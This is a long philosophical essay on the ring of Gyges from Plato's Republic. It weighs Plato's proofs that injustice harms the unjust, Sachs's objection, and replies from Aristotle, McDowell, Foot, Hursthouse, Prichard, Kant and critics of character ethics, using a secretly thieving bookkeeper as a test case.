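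Plato would say that the bookkeeper's reason serves his appetite. Reason's own aim is to find out what is really good for the whole person, but in this man it only works out how to get money. Annas (1978), in *Plato and Common Morality*, discusses Richard Kraut's distinction between two kinds of rule by reason, which applies here. Reason can rule by winning its struggles with desire, or it can rule in the sense that the person's aims and values are those of reason. Kraut admits that the main argument of Book IV establishes only the first kind, which people with very different values can have. Plato's example of the thirsty man shows that calculation can defeat a craving, and the bookkeeper's calculation does this every day.

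### The comparison with health

At the end of Book IV, Socrates compares justice in the soul with health in the body. A body is healthy when its elements stand in their natural order and sick when they do not, and he says the same of the soul. Just actions produce order in the soul, as wholesome food does in the body, and unjust actions produce disorder. Penner, in *Platonic Justice and What We Mean by ‘Justice’*, sets out the conclusion that, since all the food, drink, wealth and power in the world do a man no good if his health is ruined, they do him no good if his soul is ruined. Glaucon now finds it absurd even to ask whether injustice benefits the person who commits it.

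The comparison suits the ring because a man with a hidden tumour is no healthier for having kept it from his doctor. Socrates goes further in Book IX (trans. Shorey, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), saying that a wrongdoer who escapes detection becomes worse, while punishment tames the brutish part of one who is caught and frees the gentle part. The simple model of crime treats getting caught as a loss to the thief, but Plato treats it as a cure, which the ring-bearer never receives. Socrates gives no evidence that punishment usually has this effect, and many people are no gentler when they leave prison than when they entered.

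The comparison with illness also assumes that injustice is a disorder, which is the point in dispute. A sick man usually has a fever or pain, or can no longer do something he used to do. The bookkeeper sleeps well, enjoys his dinner and does his accounts without a mistake, so Socrates still has to explain what the bookkeeper has lost.

### The tyrant's soul

The first proof describes five kinds of people. Reason rules the best, love of honour the second, and love of money the third. The fourth follows whatever harmless desire he happens to have, and lawless desire rules the fifth, the tyrannical man. When Socrates asks who is happier, he compares only the first and the last.

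Plato writes that everyone probably has lawless desires. They come out in dreams, when reason is asleep and the rest of the soul imagines incest or murder without shame. Law and better desires usually restrain them. In the tyrannical man, one great passion takes over and drives out whatever in him could still feel shame, until he does while awake what he used to do only in dreams. He spends his income, then borrows, then robs his parents and beats them if they resist. After that he breaks into houses, steals cloaks from people out late at night and plunders temples.

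Socrates wants this man's happiness to be judged by someone who has lived in a tyrant's house and seen him without his stage costume. Such a witness would see a soul much like a city under a tyrant. Its best part is a slave to its worst, and the whole soul is poor and frightened and hardly ever does what it really wants.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how these miseries follow from one another. The tyrannical man's appetite has no limit, so he gets a new desire whenever he notices something he could want. He cannot satisfy all his desires, because some are too difficult to satisfy and others conflict. He therefore always feels poor, regrets what he failed to get, and fears failing again. A philosopher, by contrast, wants to do whatever is best, and there is nearly always some best thing she can do.

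Glaucon declares the just man happiest and the tyrant unhappiest. Socrates asks if he may add that this is true even if gods and men don't know what the two men are like, and Glaucon agrees. That addition makes the proof an answer to Glaucon's challenge.

Plato's proof that injustice harms the person who commits it works well for a compulsive wrongdoer. The ring would let him go anywhere unseen, but it would not stop his desires from multiplying or conflicting, as when he wants both his brother's company and his brother's death.

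The bookkeeper has few desires and satisfies them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia accepts that a person who lives for honour or money can escape regret, frustration and fear if he is well educated, has limited options and lives in orderly surroundings. The claim is about the lower classes of Plato's ideal city, but it also fits the bookkeeper if he has no mixed feelings about stealing. Such a person's happiness is less secure than a philosopher's because it depends on his circumstances, but the ring would make the bookkeeper's circumstances much safer.

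Plato might reply that small thefts strengthen appetite and that the bookkeeper will end up like the tyrant. Some thieves do get greedier, but others take the same amount for thirty years and retire, and nothing in the first proof explains why they should be miserable.

### The slave-owner in an empty place

Socrates thinks a man with a tyrant's character is unhappier still if he has the bad luck to become a real tyrant. He explains why with a story structured rather like that of the ring. In both, a man's surroundings change while his character stays the same.

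Rich citizens who own many slaves rule over others as a tyrant does, on a smaller scale. Glaucon agrees that these owners do not fear their slaves, because the whole city is ready to defend each owner. Suppose a god takes a man with fifty or more slaves and sets him down, with his wife, children, property and slaves, in an empty place where no free man can come to his rescue.

Glaucon says the man would be terrified that the slaves would kill him and his family. He would at once have to flatter some of his own slaves, make them promises and free them, though he would not want to.

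Socrates then has the god surround the place with neighbours who do not accept that one man may be another's master, and who would inflict the harshest punishment on any master they caught. The man now has enemies on every side, and Socrates says that a tyrant lives in the same kind of prison. The tyrant is greedy for new sights, but he is the only citizen who cannot travel or go to the festivals, so he hides in his house and envies everyone who goes out. He cannot control himself yet has to control everyone else, like a sick man who has to spend his life fighting other people.

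Glaucon is surely right that the slave-owner would be afraid, since fifty people have good reason to hate him and he cannot guard himself while he sleeps. But nothing in the story suggests that he was a worse man than other slave-owners, and his soul did not change on the journey. At home he owned the same slaves and felt safe. He is afraid now because he has lost the city's protection, the sort of danger that led Hobbes to say people need confederates.

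Suppose instead that the slaves cannot hurt the master, because no weapon can wound him, and that he does not need their work, because he never gets tired or hungry. He would then have no reason to make them promises or free any of them. He would still be holding fifty people against their will, so his injustice would be as great as before, but he would no longer be afraid. A master can also be afraid without being cruel. A gentle master in the same empty place might lie awake too, since his slaves may want freedom more than gentle treatment.

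The ring alone would help the slave-owner only a little. He could hide from his slaves, but he would have to reappear to give orders, and his wife and children would still be visible.

Plato could answer that a man with a tyrant's appetites always needs other people, however strong he is, because somebody has to provide the feasts, lovers and applause he wants. Many human desires depend on other people in this way, and force cannot get a man a friend. Socrates says that tyrannical people are always masters or slaves and never taste true friendship, which would be a real loss even to someone whom nobody could hurt. But it is a loss only to someone who wants friends, and a person who wrongs only strangers may still have friends, or a spouse who loves him, as the bookkeeper does.

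### The judge who has tasted every pleasure

A tyrant could accept the first proof and still be unmoved. He might admit that his desires are hard to satisfy but say that what he does get is worth more than anything a philosopher enjoys. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why Socrates offers two more proofs, both about pleasure.

The second proof compares three kinds of people: those who love wisdom, those who love honour and those who love gain. Each considers his own life the most pleasant. The money-lover thinks learning is worthless unless it pays, and the honour-lover thinks it is smoke unless it brings him distinction. To settle the matter, Plato has Socrates ask who is the best judge. A good judge needs experience, intelligence and skill in argument. The philosopher has known the pleasures of gain since childhood, and honour comes to anyone who succeeds at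 what he does, including the wise. The other two have never experienced the pleasure of understanding how things really are. The philosopher is also the one who relies on intelligence and argument. So the others should accept his ranking, which puts learning first, honour second and gain last.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher need not have lived as a grown man devoted to money; he only has to know more about the money-lover's pleasures than the money-lover knows about his. That seems fair, but his experience may not include the pleasure Glaucon asked about. The ring-bearer knows what it is like to have money and to take a purse in a crowded market with no risk, while a philosopher who has always been just knows only the first.

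Even if the ranking of pleasures is correct, it covers what people enjoy, not how they get it. A ring-bearer who loves learning above everything could steal rare books to read and still agree with the ranking completely. To show that he has made a mistake, Socrates would need to explain how stealing the books spoils the pleasure of reading them.

The proof may persuade the bookkeeper that he has chosen the wrong hobby. He might then spend the stolen money on geometry lessons.

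### True and false pleasures

Socrates calls the third proof the greatest and most decisive. He says that pleasure and pain are opposites with a calm state between them. Sick people say that nothing is sweeter than being well, although they did not notice this when they were well. They are moving from pain to calm, and the calm feels like pleasure by contrast, as grey looks white to someone who has only seen black. Socrates imagines a person carried from the bottom of the world to the middle, who thinks he has reached the top because he has never seen the real top.

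Plato thinks most bodily pleasures, including the strongest, are partly relief from pain. Eating, for example, is pleasant because it relieves the pain of hunger. He also recognizes pure pleasures, which neither follow pain nor leave any behind, and his main example is pleasant smells.

Socrates then compares ignorance with hunger. Both are kinds of emptiness, and filling an emptiness with what suits one's nature is pleasant. Knowledge concerns things that never change, whereas food and drink perish. Socrates thinks that unchanging things are more real, so a person who learns is more really filled and gets a truer pleasure. He compares people who live for feasting to cattle with their heads bent over the table, kicking and butting one another to get more of something that cannot fill them.

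He even calculates the difference. The Greeks counted both ends of a series, so the tyrannical man stands third from the money-lover, and the money-lover stands third from the man ruled by reason, whom Socrates calls the king. Three times three is nine, and nine cubed is

9 × 9 × 9 = 729.

Socrates concludes that the king lives 729 times more pleasantly than the tyrant. He adds that the number fits human life if days and nights do, probably because a year has about 364½ days and as many nights. Shorey advises readers in his notes not to take the calculation too seriously. Socrates reaches 729 by cubing nine, which he gets by multiplying two distances along the same line. A straight count from the king puts the tyrant fifth, and five cubed is only 125. Socrates also never explains why pleasure should shrink with the cube.

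Without the number, Socrates still has a fair point about craving. A man who steals to quiet a craving gets brief relief before it returns. The ring would let him steal as often as he liked, but the relief would never last. But many thefts have nothing to do with craving. If a ring-bearer steals a bottle of perfume, he gets a pleasure that Socrates himself calls pure, and the perfume smells the same as if he had paid for it. The part of the proof about learning also assumes that unchanging things are more real and that what is more real is more satisfying. Someone who doubts either premise has no reason to accept the conclusion.

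After the proofs, Socrates pictures the soul as three creatures inside the shape of a man: a small human being, a lion and a many-headed beast. He argues that anyone who says injustice benefits the unjust man is recommending that he feed the beast and starve the human being. Nobody would think it worthwhile to sell his daughter to cruel masters for gold, he says, so it cannot be worthwhile for a man to enslave the best part of himself for gold. Socrates puts this as a conditional, about gold taken "if the result" is such slavery, so the bookkeeper can agree with it and say that it does not describe him.

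### With or without the ring

In Book X, Plato has Socrates claim that he has met the challenge. Socrates says that justice is in itself the best thing for the soul, and that the soul should do what is just whether or not it has the ring of Gyges, and even if it also has the helmet of Hades, which makes its wearer invisible in Homer.

Socrates then asks Glaucon to return a loan. For the sake of argument, he had let the just man seem unjust and the unjust man seem just, and he now wants justice to have its reputation back. He says that the gods, at least, always know who is just, and that they reward such people in life and after death. He has waited until now to mention these rewards so that nobody can say his case depends on them.

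### Sachs's objection

Glaucon asked why a man with the ring should not steal. Socrates answered that a man is better off with a well-ordered soul. In his 1963 article "A Fallacy in Plato's Republic", the philosopher David Sachs argued that Socrates had answered a different question from the one Glaucon asked.

Penner lays out the reasoning that Sachs criticised in three steps:

1. People with well-ordered souls are always happier than people with disordered souls, whatever the latter get away with.
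2. So the just are always happier than the unjust.
3. So Thrasymachus, Glaucon and Adeimantus are wrong to suppose that successful injustice makes people happier.

Step 2 follows from step 1 if "just" means having psychic justice, but step 3 follows from step 2 only if "just" means practising ordinary justice, because the three men were discussing ordinary justice. If the word changes its meaning between these steps, the argument proves nothing about theft.

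The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says Plato has to show that people with just souls avoid acting unjustly and that they do what justice requires, such as looking after their parents. He does not have to show that everyone who acts justly has a just soul, since some people do the right thing for bad reasons. To show that just people avoid injustice, Socrates asks whether a man with a just soul would steal gold left with him for safekeeping, rob a temple, betray a friend, break an oath or commit adultery. Glaucon says no, and they move on. Socrates offers even less support for the claim that just people do what justice requires.

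Penner thinks Sachs's charge rests on a mistake about language. Before the doctor Hippocrates, many Greeks believed that the Sacred Disease was possession by a spirit. But when their child had a seizure, they wanted help with whatever the disease really was, which was epilepsy. In the same way, Thrasymachus and the brothers wanted to know about justice, whatever it really is. If it is a condition of the soul, they were asking about that condition without knowing it. Payne (2011), in *Justice as Self-Transmitting Power and Just Acts in Republic 4*, also denies that Plato has two conceptions of justice. He reads justice in Book IV as a power in individual souls that passes itself on to cities through actions that benefit others.

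Penner may be right about what the word "justice" refers to, but he grants that Plato still has to give readers some reason to believe that a self-interested condition of the soul could be justice at all. Whichever condition deserves the name, the bookkeeper's employer wants to know whether a man with a well-ordered soul would leave the money alone. Payne's reading would reassure him if good order in a soul does spread to other people, but someone who shares Sachs's doubt will want Plato to prove that it does.

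Annas reports a smaller correction from the philosopher Gregory Vlastos. Plato has to show that a person benefits from being reliably just, but he never tries to prove that every just act is beneficial. To refute him, a ring-bearer would therefore have to show that he is better off as the sort of man who steals, not just that one theft was profitable.

### What could join the two kinds of justice

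Terence Irwin, Richard Kraut and John Cooper look to the philosopher's knowledge for the link between having a harmonious soul and treating others justly. Plato's philosophers study the forms, unchanging realities such as beauty itself, which only the mind can grasp. The highest is the form of the good. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, Plato takes goodness to be a kind of unity, so a philosopher who understands it will see that harmony makes her own soul good. That alone would not give her a reason to return someone's purse, but Plato also says that she will want to imitate the order she sees among the forms. On this interpretation, she will want to produce such order in the world as well as in herself, and so will treat other people justly.

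The main evidence against this is that Socrates says eight times that the philosophers in his ideal city must be compelled to rule. If knowledge made them eager to put the world in order, they should not need compelling. Eric Brown, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's article, thinks that their justice moves them to obey the law, and that the law requires them to rule. In a city without such a law, a philosopher with the ring would lack that reason to serve anyone.

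Even if knowledge does make people act justly, very few people would have the knowledge to resist the ring's temptation. Plato's philosophers need years of mathematics before they can understand the good, and the Lydian shepherd who finds the ring would not have had that training. Annas notes the same difficulty for any reply to Sachs that requires knowledge of the forms, since only a few people could then be just in Plato's sense, and ordinary morality would not lead people to that kind of justice.

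Brown and Rachel Singpurwalla instead explain just behaviour by a person's upbringing. In Books II and III, Socrates describes how carefully chosen stories and music will teach the future guardians of the city to love what is fine and hate what is shameful before they are old enough to understand why. The training is permanent, like a dye that cannot be washed out. If everyone with a well-ordered soul has grown up this way, they act justly because of how they were raised. Aristotle too held that people become just by practising just acts.

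This reply applies to more people, since a guardian does not have to be a philosopher. It would even apply to a ring-bearer from an ordinary society if his parents had happened to raise him to hate theft itself. But Adeimantus complained that fathers and poets in his own society praise justice for its rewards. A boy taught this way learns to protect his reputation, which the ring would let him do even while he steals.

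If the right upbringing produces both inner harmony and just behaviour, the harmony may not be what keeps a man honest. Someone might acquire it by temperament or by long practice at self-control, without ever learning to respect other people's property. The appeal to upbringing also gives a grown man who was raised badly no reason not to steal, because it explains only why people who were raised better would not.

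Brown also mentions that the link could be treated as a bold empirical hypothesis that everyone who wants to do wrong in fact has an unbalanced soul. Philosophers could not establish this by argument, and he says it would take an army of psychologists to find out. If the hypothesis is true, it applies to every ring-bearer, including the shepherd and the bookkeeper, wherever they grew up. But it would show only that people with balanced souls do no wrong, not that they also help their parents or their city.

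The psychologists would need a way to recognise a balanced soul that did not depend on whether the person steals. They might look for regret, fear, conflicting desires and endless cravings, the signs Socrates lists in the tyrant. The bookkeeper, if such people exist, would be healthy by this test, and one such man would be enough to refute the hypothesis. If the psychologists counted stealing itself as a symptom, they could call him sick without examining him, but the diagnosis would only restate that he steals.

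## The answer that justice needs no further reward

Plato tried to give people like the bookkeeper a reason to stop stealing by arguing that theft made them worse off than they knew. Other philosophers think an honest person needs no such proof. Some say Glaucon's picture of a good life was too narrow, because acting justly is part of living well. Others say a person has reason to be just whether or not it makes him happy.

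### Aristotle on virtue and self-control

Plato's pupil Aristotle thought that a happy life consists in acting well over many years, and he counted acting justly as part of acting well. He says that nobody would call a man just if he did not enjoy acting justly. A just man therefore needs no further reward, because he is already doing what he likes. But Aristotle thought that happiness requires health, friends and some money as well as virtue, and he says that anyone who calls a good man happy on the rack is talking nonsense. He could admit that Glaucon's tortured just man is miserable and still deny that justice is a burden.

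In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes virtue from self-control, which older translations call continence. A self-controlled man resists strong, bad appetites, while a temperate man has no bad appetites. In the chapter *Continence and incontinence not identical with keeping and breaking a resolution*, Aristotle adds that neither man acts against reason for the sake of bodily pleasure, but the self-controlled man would have enjoyed doing so. Among those who give in, the weak-willed man chases pleasures he thinks he should avoid, while the profligate man chases them because he thinks he should.

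Aristotle is writing about bodily pleasures, but his distinctions also fit a ring-bearer who finds a stranger's purse in an empty room.

| Character | Does he want the purse? | Does he think he should take it? | Does he take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just | No | No | No |
| Self-controlled | Yes | No | No |
| Weak-willed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unjust | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Glaucon's "just man" wants to steal and refrains only because he fears getting caught. By Aristotle's standards, he was unjust before he put on the ring, so Glaucon has given both rings to unjust men. Glaucon would reply that all men are unjust in this way, but he would have to argue for that claim.

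Aristotle does not think self-control requires sticking to every plan. In Sophocles' play *Philoctetes*, Ulysses persuades Neoptolemus to lie, but Neoptolemus later abandons the deception because he takes pleasure in the truth. Aristotle does not call him weak-willed for breaking his resolution, because the pleasure was noble. The same would be true of a ring-bearer who planned a theft but found he disliked it too much to go through with it.

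Aristotle held that people become just by performing just acts, as they become builders by building. This raises a puzzle, because it seems that someone would already have to be just to perform such acts. Aristotle answers that a child can write a correct sentence by copying one, before he knows any grammar. To act as a just man acts, a person must also know what he is doing, choose it for its own sake and do it from a firm and lasting character. A boy who hands in lost coins to please his father has started to become just, but if he got the ring at that age, he would have little reason to go on handing them in.

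### Gains that do not count

*Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) develops Aristotle's distinction with the example of kindness. A kind person notices that a situation calls for kindness, and this is his whole reason for acting. If he also needed the reward of a good reputation, McDowell says, the act would not be kind. The ring therefore doesn't take away a kind person's reason for acting kindly.

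McDowell, following Aristotle, holds that the kind person and someone who walks past see the situation differently. The one who walks past may know in a sense what he ought to do, but a contrary desire has clouded his view of it. This is McDowell's reply to the objection that someone could notice exactly what the kind person notices and still walk past, in which case kindness would require something besides noticing, such as a desire to help.

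McDowell thinks the self-controlled person's view is clouded too. Suppose the just man decided by weighing reasons, and gave the owner's right to his purse a weight of 50 and the money a weight of 10. He would leave the purse alone, but he would also feel some pull towards it, in proportion to the 10, and he would take it if the money weighed 60. It would then be hard to say how he differed from a self-controlled man. McDowell's answer is that for a virtuous person the owner's right "silences" the money rather than outweighing it, so in this situation the money is no reason at all to take the purse, however much there is.

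In the simple model of the choice, the ring reduces the expected loss to zero, so any positive gain g makes a person cheat. But if the money has no value to McDowell's virtuous person, his g is also zero, and he stays honest even when no one can catch him.

On McDowell's view, virtuous people still care about ordinary goods. A brave soldier wants to live, but when courage requires him to stay, he does not treat the danger as a reason to run away. The view is harder to accept in the case of an honest woman who is about to lose her house and finds a fortune that nobody will ever miss. She can go on wanting the house, but McDowell has to say that saving it gives her no reason at all to keep the money.

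Some philosophers who find this implausible say that virtue can require real sacrifice, and that the virtuous person differs from the self-controlled one simply in feeling no inner conflict. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* argues that at most one of these claims is true. If virtue requires real sacrifice, the virtuous person can reasonably be upset about what she loses, and she differs from the self-controlled person only in degree. This matters for the ring because a person who is still tempted by the money might one day take it.

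### Philippa Foot changes her mind twice

The British philosopher Philippa Foot worked on Glaucon's question for most of her career and gave three different answers. In "Moral Beliefs" (1959) she set out to refute Thrasymachus by showing that justice benefits the just person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she compared injustice with an injury to a limb. A man may have a good reason to accept an injury, but he always has some reason to avoid it, because he needs his limbs for almost anything he might want to do. Foot thought people need the virtues in the same way, because they live among others who can help or hinder them.

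The obvious difficulty is what Philippa Foot called the tight corner, where a just act brings a person great loss, perhaps even death. In 1959 she replied that we should ask whether a person benefits from being just, not whether he benefits from each just act. She also doubted that an unjust man could hide his character from everyone around him, and thought that staying on guard would take enormous effort. The ring would save him much of that effort, but he would still have to be careful about what he said to others.

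Foot later decided that this answer failed for justice, because a just person must be ready to act against his own interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Philippa Foot* reports the philosopher Gavin Lawrence's objection that her early argument had already allowed for this, since she had claimed only that justice generally benefits the just person. She never explained why a general defence was not enough, so her change of mind is not in itself an argument against her earlier view.

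By 1972 Foot had given up trying to prove that justice benefits the just person. Her *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* argues against the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who distinguished two kinds of "ought". A hypothetical imperative applies to a person only if he wants a certain thing. Advice about which train to take home, for example, no longer applies to a traveller who is not going home. A categorical imperative applies to a person whatever he wants, and Kant thought moral duties were of this kind.

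Foot agrees that people do not withdraw a moral "ought" when they learn that someone has no wish to obey it. But rules of etiquette work the same way. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room will not withdraw the instruction just because the member is resigning tomorrow. The rule still applies to the member, but it may give him no reason to obey. Foot thinks nobody has shown that morality is different, so a man who sees no reason to be moral "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency".

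On this view the Lydian shepherd was a villain, but he did nothing irrational if he wanted the throne. Another shepherd might care about the king and so have a reason to leave him alone. Foot thinks Kant overlooked such people because he assumed that every motive except duty is ultimately a desire for one's own happiness. A man can want others to be well, or want everyone to have a certain minimum of respect. He may also want to live openly with his neighbours, so that "it is not all the same to him to lie and conceal," and he would still want this if a ring made lying safe.

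Critics feared that, on this view, people who do not care about morality would have no reason to act morally. Foot answered with the example of the siege of Leningrad. The citizens who held the city against the Germans depended on one another's loyalty, and they were not troubled that only loyalty kept the others at their posts. She suggested that people should think of themselves as volunteers in the cause of justice. McDowell disagreed in a 1978 article. *Categorical Moral Requirements* (2022) defends his view that moral reasons do not depend on a person's desires.

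Foot's second change of mind came from reading her friend Warren Quinn. In *Rationality and Goodness*, Foot (2004) describes a farm boy from the Sudetenland who wrote to his parents in February 1944 that he was about to die because he had refused to join the SS. Theories of rationality based on satisfying one's desires or looking after one's own good have trouble explaining why his choice was rational. It does not help to say that he wanted to refuse more than he wanted to live, since one could say of any choice that the person wanted it most.

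Philosophers usually start with a theory of rationality and then try to fit moral action into it. Quinn asked why anyone should think rationality important if it could recommend shameful acts. Foot concluded that a theory of rationality must be bad if it implies that the farm boy acted irrationally. On her view, justice itself gives a rational person reasons to act, as do his interests, his desires and the needs of his family.

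In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot explains where such reasons come from. To tell whether an animal or plant is defective, one must know how its kind lives. A blue tit without the blue patch on its head can live as other blue tits do, so the missing patch is not a defect. Human beings live by acting on reasons and need to be able to trust one another's promises, so Foot regards a person who ignores such reasons as having a defective will, even if the defect does not harm him. She quotes the philosopher Peter Geach, who compared the human need for virtues with a bee's need for its sting. A bee without a sting is defective, even though a bee may die when it uses its sting.

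Foot also tells a story, from the memoirs of the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin, that resembles the story of the ring. The explorer Mikluho-Maklay had a servant who had taken the job on condition that Maklay never photographed him. One day Maklay found the man asleep and badly wanted the picture for his research. The servant would never have known, but Maklay kept his promise. Foot thinks the promise gave him reason enough not to take the picture. Aristotle might have called Maklay self-controlled rather than virtuous, since he was tempted.

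Foot does not claim that moral reasons always outweigh other reasons. A prisoner of war may lie to save himself, and someone may break a trivial promise to do something he has wanted to do for years. So a ring-bearer could argue that his case is an exception, though he would find it hard to defend murdering a king for his throne.

A more serious limit is that Foot assumes from the start that justice is a virtue. She says she is addressing a "moral doubter", someone who is attached to morality but worries about whether it is rational, and she sets aside Thrasymachus, who denies that justice is a virtue. Glaucon is such a doubter, and Foot can tell him that he has no proof because he has been looking in the wrong place. But the shepherd could reply that he does not mind having what she calls a defective will.

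### Virtue as the best bet

Foot eventually stopped trying to show that justice benefits the just person. In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), Rosalind Hursthouse defends a weaker version of the claim. She compares the advice to be virtuous with a doctor's advice to stop smoking and exercise. Some people follow the doctor's advice and die young, and some smokers live to ninety, but the doctor is still right because no other way of living gives a patient a better chance of a long, healthy life. Hursthouse thinks virtue likewise gives people the best chance of a good life but doesn't guarantee one. Parents who love their children seem to agree, since they teach them honesty for the children's own sake and not just for other people's.

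Hursthouse's argument suits people who do not know how their lives will turn out. The ring-bearer knows he will not be caught, which changes the odds for him, as they would change for a patient who learned that smoke could not hurt him. Hursthouse could answer that he is counting only some of the losses, since she thinks good and wicked people disagree about what a loss is. Where the shepherd sees a palace and a crown, an honest man in his place would see a wife who helped him commit murder and a court full of people he had to deceive. But this answer works only for someone who already minds such things, and Hursthouse does not expect to convert the wicked by argument.

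### Prichard and Kant on the demand for a reason

The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard thought that Plato should have refused Glaucon's request. In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?*, Prichard (1912) says the request arises when someone notices how much his duties require him to give up, wonders whether they are really duties and, "like Glaucon", asks for a proof. Hurka (2014) writes in *Underivative Duty* that other philosophers of the period shared Prichard's main views, but that Prichard often stated them most forcefully and defended them best.

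Prichard says that proving to a man that he will be happier if he keeps his promises will make him want to keep them, but will not teach him that he ought to. Proof that a medicine would cure him would likewise make him want to take it. Showing that keeping promises is enjoyable in itself doesn't help either, says Prichard, who mentions golf here, as McAleer does. If Socrates had shown that justice is part of a happy life as putting is part of golf, Glaucon would have had everything he asked for, but Prichard would say that he still had only a reason to want to be just.

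Prichard also rejects the idea that people ought to pay their debts because payment does some good, such as making the creditor more comfortable. He thinks people can see that this is not the reason when they ask themselves why they should pay. He adds that an unjust act often does more good on balance than a just one. A ring-bearer who took a miser's gold and gave it to the poor might be an example.

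Prichard himself thinks that people see their obligations directly, as they see that a three-sided figure must have three angles. They may first need more facts. Giving a man a present seems like a duty only once you know that he has done you a kindness. Once they know the relevant facts, they need no proof of the obligation. Someone who doubts that he should repay a loan should put himself in that situation, or imagine it vividly, and think again about what he owes, just as someone who doubts that 7 times 4 is 28 should do the sum again.

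This comparison with arithmetic is weakest where people disagree. Two people who get different answers to a sum can settle it by counting pebbles. If the shepherd looks carefully at the sleeping king and sees no obligation, Prichard can only say that the shepherd's moral development is incomplete or that he has overlooked some fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that modern readers who make Glaucon choose between duty and consequences distort Plato, who was asking how justice is related to a successful life. Plato may not have confused the two questions, but Prichard can still say that Plato answered the less important one.

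In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant imagines a man whose rule is to increase his fortune by every safe means. Someone has left money in his care and died without leaving any record of it, so nobody can prove that the money is not his. Kant asks whether everyone could follow the rule that a person may deny holding a deposit when nobody can prove otherwise. He argues that they could not, because people would then stop leaving deposits. The man can profit from his rule only because other people do not follow it.

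A ring-bearer may reply that other people do not have rings, and that deposits will survive one secret thief. He could also describe his rule more narrowly, as "keep a deposit if you own the only magic ring in the world," which everyone could adopt without ending deposits. A Kantian would answer that the ring-bearer is still using the depositor merely as a means, in a way she could not agree to. This answer describes the wrong better, but the ring-bearer may ask again why it should matter to him.

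Morris and Singpurwalla think the Kantian approach may promise the best reply to Glaucon but is also the hardest to carry out. Kantians hold that every rational being owes just treatment to every other and has reason to give it. This would protect the sleeping traveller whom the merchant had no interest in befriending. But Kantians must still say what principle of rationality gives people reasons that are unconnected to any of their aims.

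### What a ring-bearer ought to do and what he will do

Even if Prichard and Kant are right about what the ring-bearer ought to do, he may not do it. Prichard says that a sense of obligation sometimes moves people to act, but he does not say how often it wins against a strong desire. He gives the example of a man who pays his bills because he is afraid of the county court. That man does what he ought, though not for the right reason, and a neighbour could not tell him from a man who pays out of duty. If he had the ring, he would probably stop paying. Kant accepted that nobody can be certain that any particular act was done purely out of duty.

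Aristotle and McDowell seem to predict that a virtuous person will leave the purse alone. Like the hypothesis about balanced souls, this prediction risks becoming true by definition. If a man who has been honest for forty years steals on his first day with the ring, they can say that he was never virtuous. His past honesty is poor evidence of his character, because a man who only feared getting caught would have behaved the same way.

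The difference between virtue and self-control also matters more over time. Suppose a self-controlled man resists any one temptation with a probability of 0.99, and that this probability stays the same from day to day. He then has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, probability of resisting a hundred temptations in a row. If he faces one every day, he has less than a 3 per cent chance of resisting them all for a year. A person whom the purse does not tempt at all does not run this risk. Real people may get better at resisting with practice, as Aristotle thought, or may grow tired.

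On Foot's 1972 view, a ring-bearer who cares about other people will treat them well for as long as he goes on caring. She admitted that he might stop caring, and thought that telling him he ought to care would not prevent it.

### Whether people have such firm characters

Some philosophers doubt that many people have the kind of character Aristotle describes. In 1999 Gilbert Harman argued that people are too quick to attribute what others do to character rather than circumstances. He suggested that character traits, as ordinarily understood, may not exist. John Doris made a more detailed case in *Lack of Character* (2002). An honest person should be honest in all sorts of situations, but psychologists have found that small changes in a situation, which should make no difference to a good person, often change what people do. Doris concludes that most people have only narrow traits. Someone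 may be reliably honest with his employer's money but regularly cheat on his taxes.

*An Unrealistic Account of Moral Reasons* (Cadilha, 2019) similarly argues that McDowell's account of practical reasoning is unrealistic on both philosophical and empirical grounds. If Doris is right, a man's honesty at work tells us little about how he would behave with the ring, which would change his situation far more than any experimenter could.

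Defenders of Aristotle can point out that he never thought virtue was common. Finding that most people lack it is no more surprising than finding that most cannot play the violin well. This protects the ideal, but it implies that a randomly chosen ring-bearer would probably not live up to it.

Julia Annas replies differently. She compares virtue with a practical skill and regards it as a disposition to act for certain reasons, not a habit of always behaving the same way. An honest woman may answer one question frankly and refuse to answer another because answering would betray a friend. An observer who counted only frank answers would call her inconsistent. In later work too, Annas begins an inquiry into morality by asking what kinds of reason a virtuous person acts on. Her point works well against crude tests of character, but it helps less when someone's behaviour changes with his mood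 or surroundings and he can give no reason for the difference.

Christian Miller takes a position between the two sides. He thinks most people have stable traits that affect what they do in many situations, but that these traits, which he calls mixed, are neither virtues nor vices. A person with a mixed character may sincerely believe that cheating is wrong and still cheat when it is safe and he can keep thinking of himself as honest. Doris would call him inconsistent, but someone who knew him well enough could predict when he would cheat. If most people are like this, Glaucon was wrong that everyone secretly wants to be a tyrant, though he may still have been right not to trust the ordinary man with the ring.

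### Virtues for a being that needs friends

Aristotle did not expect anyone to develop or use a good character alone. He says that nobody would choose to have every good thing if he had to live by himself, because humans are by nature made to live with others. The best kind of friend loves a person for his character. A ring-bearer who hides his character may have many companions, but they are fond of a man he is only pretending to be. If he shows it to them, good people will leave him, and he will have only those who find him useful or amusing. That gives him a reason not to rob strangers either, as the merchant did, because a friend who loves his honesty would not love it if he were honest only with his friends.

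This argument assumes that the ring-bearer wants such friends and that there are good people for him to find. Aristotle thought both were normal for human beings, but he knew that his account did not apply to every imaginable being. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that a god has neither virtue nor vice, because his state is higher than virtue. Later he calls it absurd to imagine the gods making contracts and returning deposits. Glaucon's ring-bearer is supposedly the equal of a god, but he would still get lonely, so Aristotle could still call him just or unjust, though he would not use either word for a being that needed nobody.

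## The answer from conscience and internalized norms

A man who finds a purse in an empty room may leave it there because he would be ashamed to take it, even though nobody would see him. On one view, such feelings come from growing up among other people. A child judges what others do, discovers that they judge him too, and gradually learns to judge himself as they would. Once he has learned this, he would still judge himself even if the ring made him invisible.

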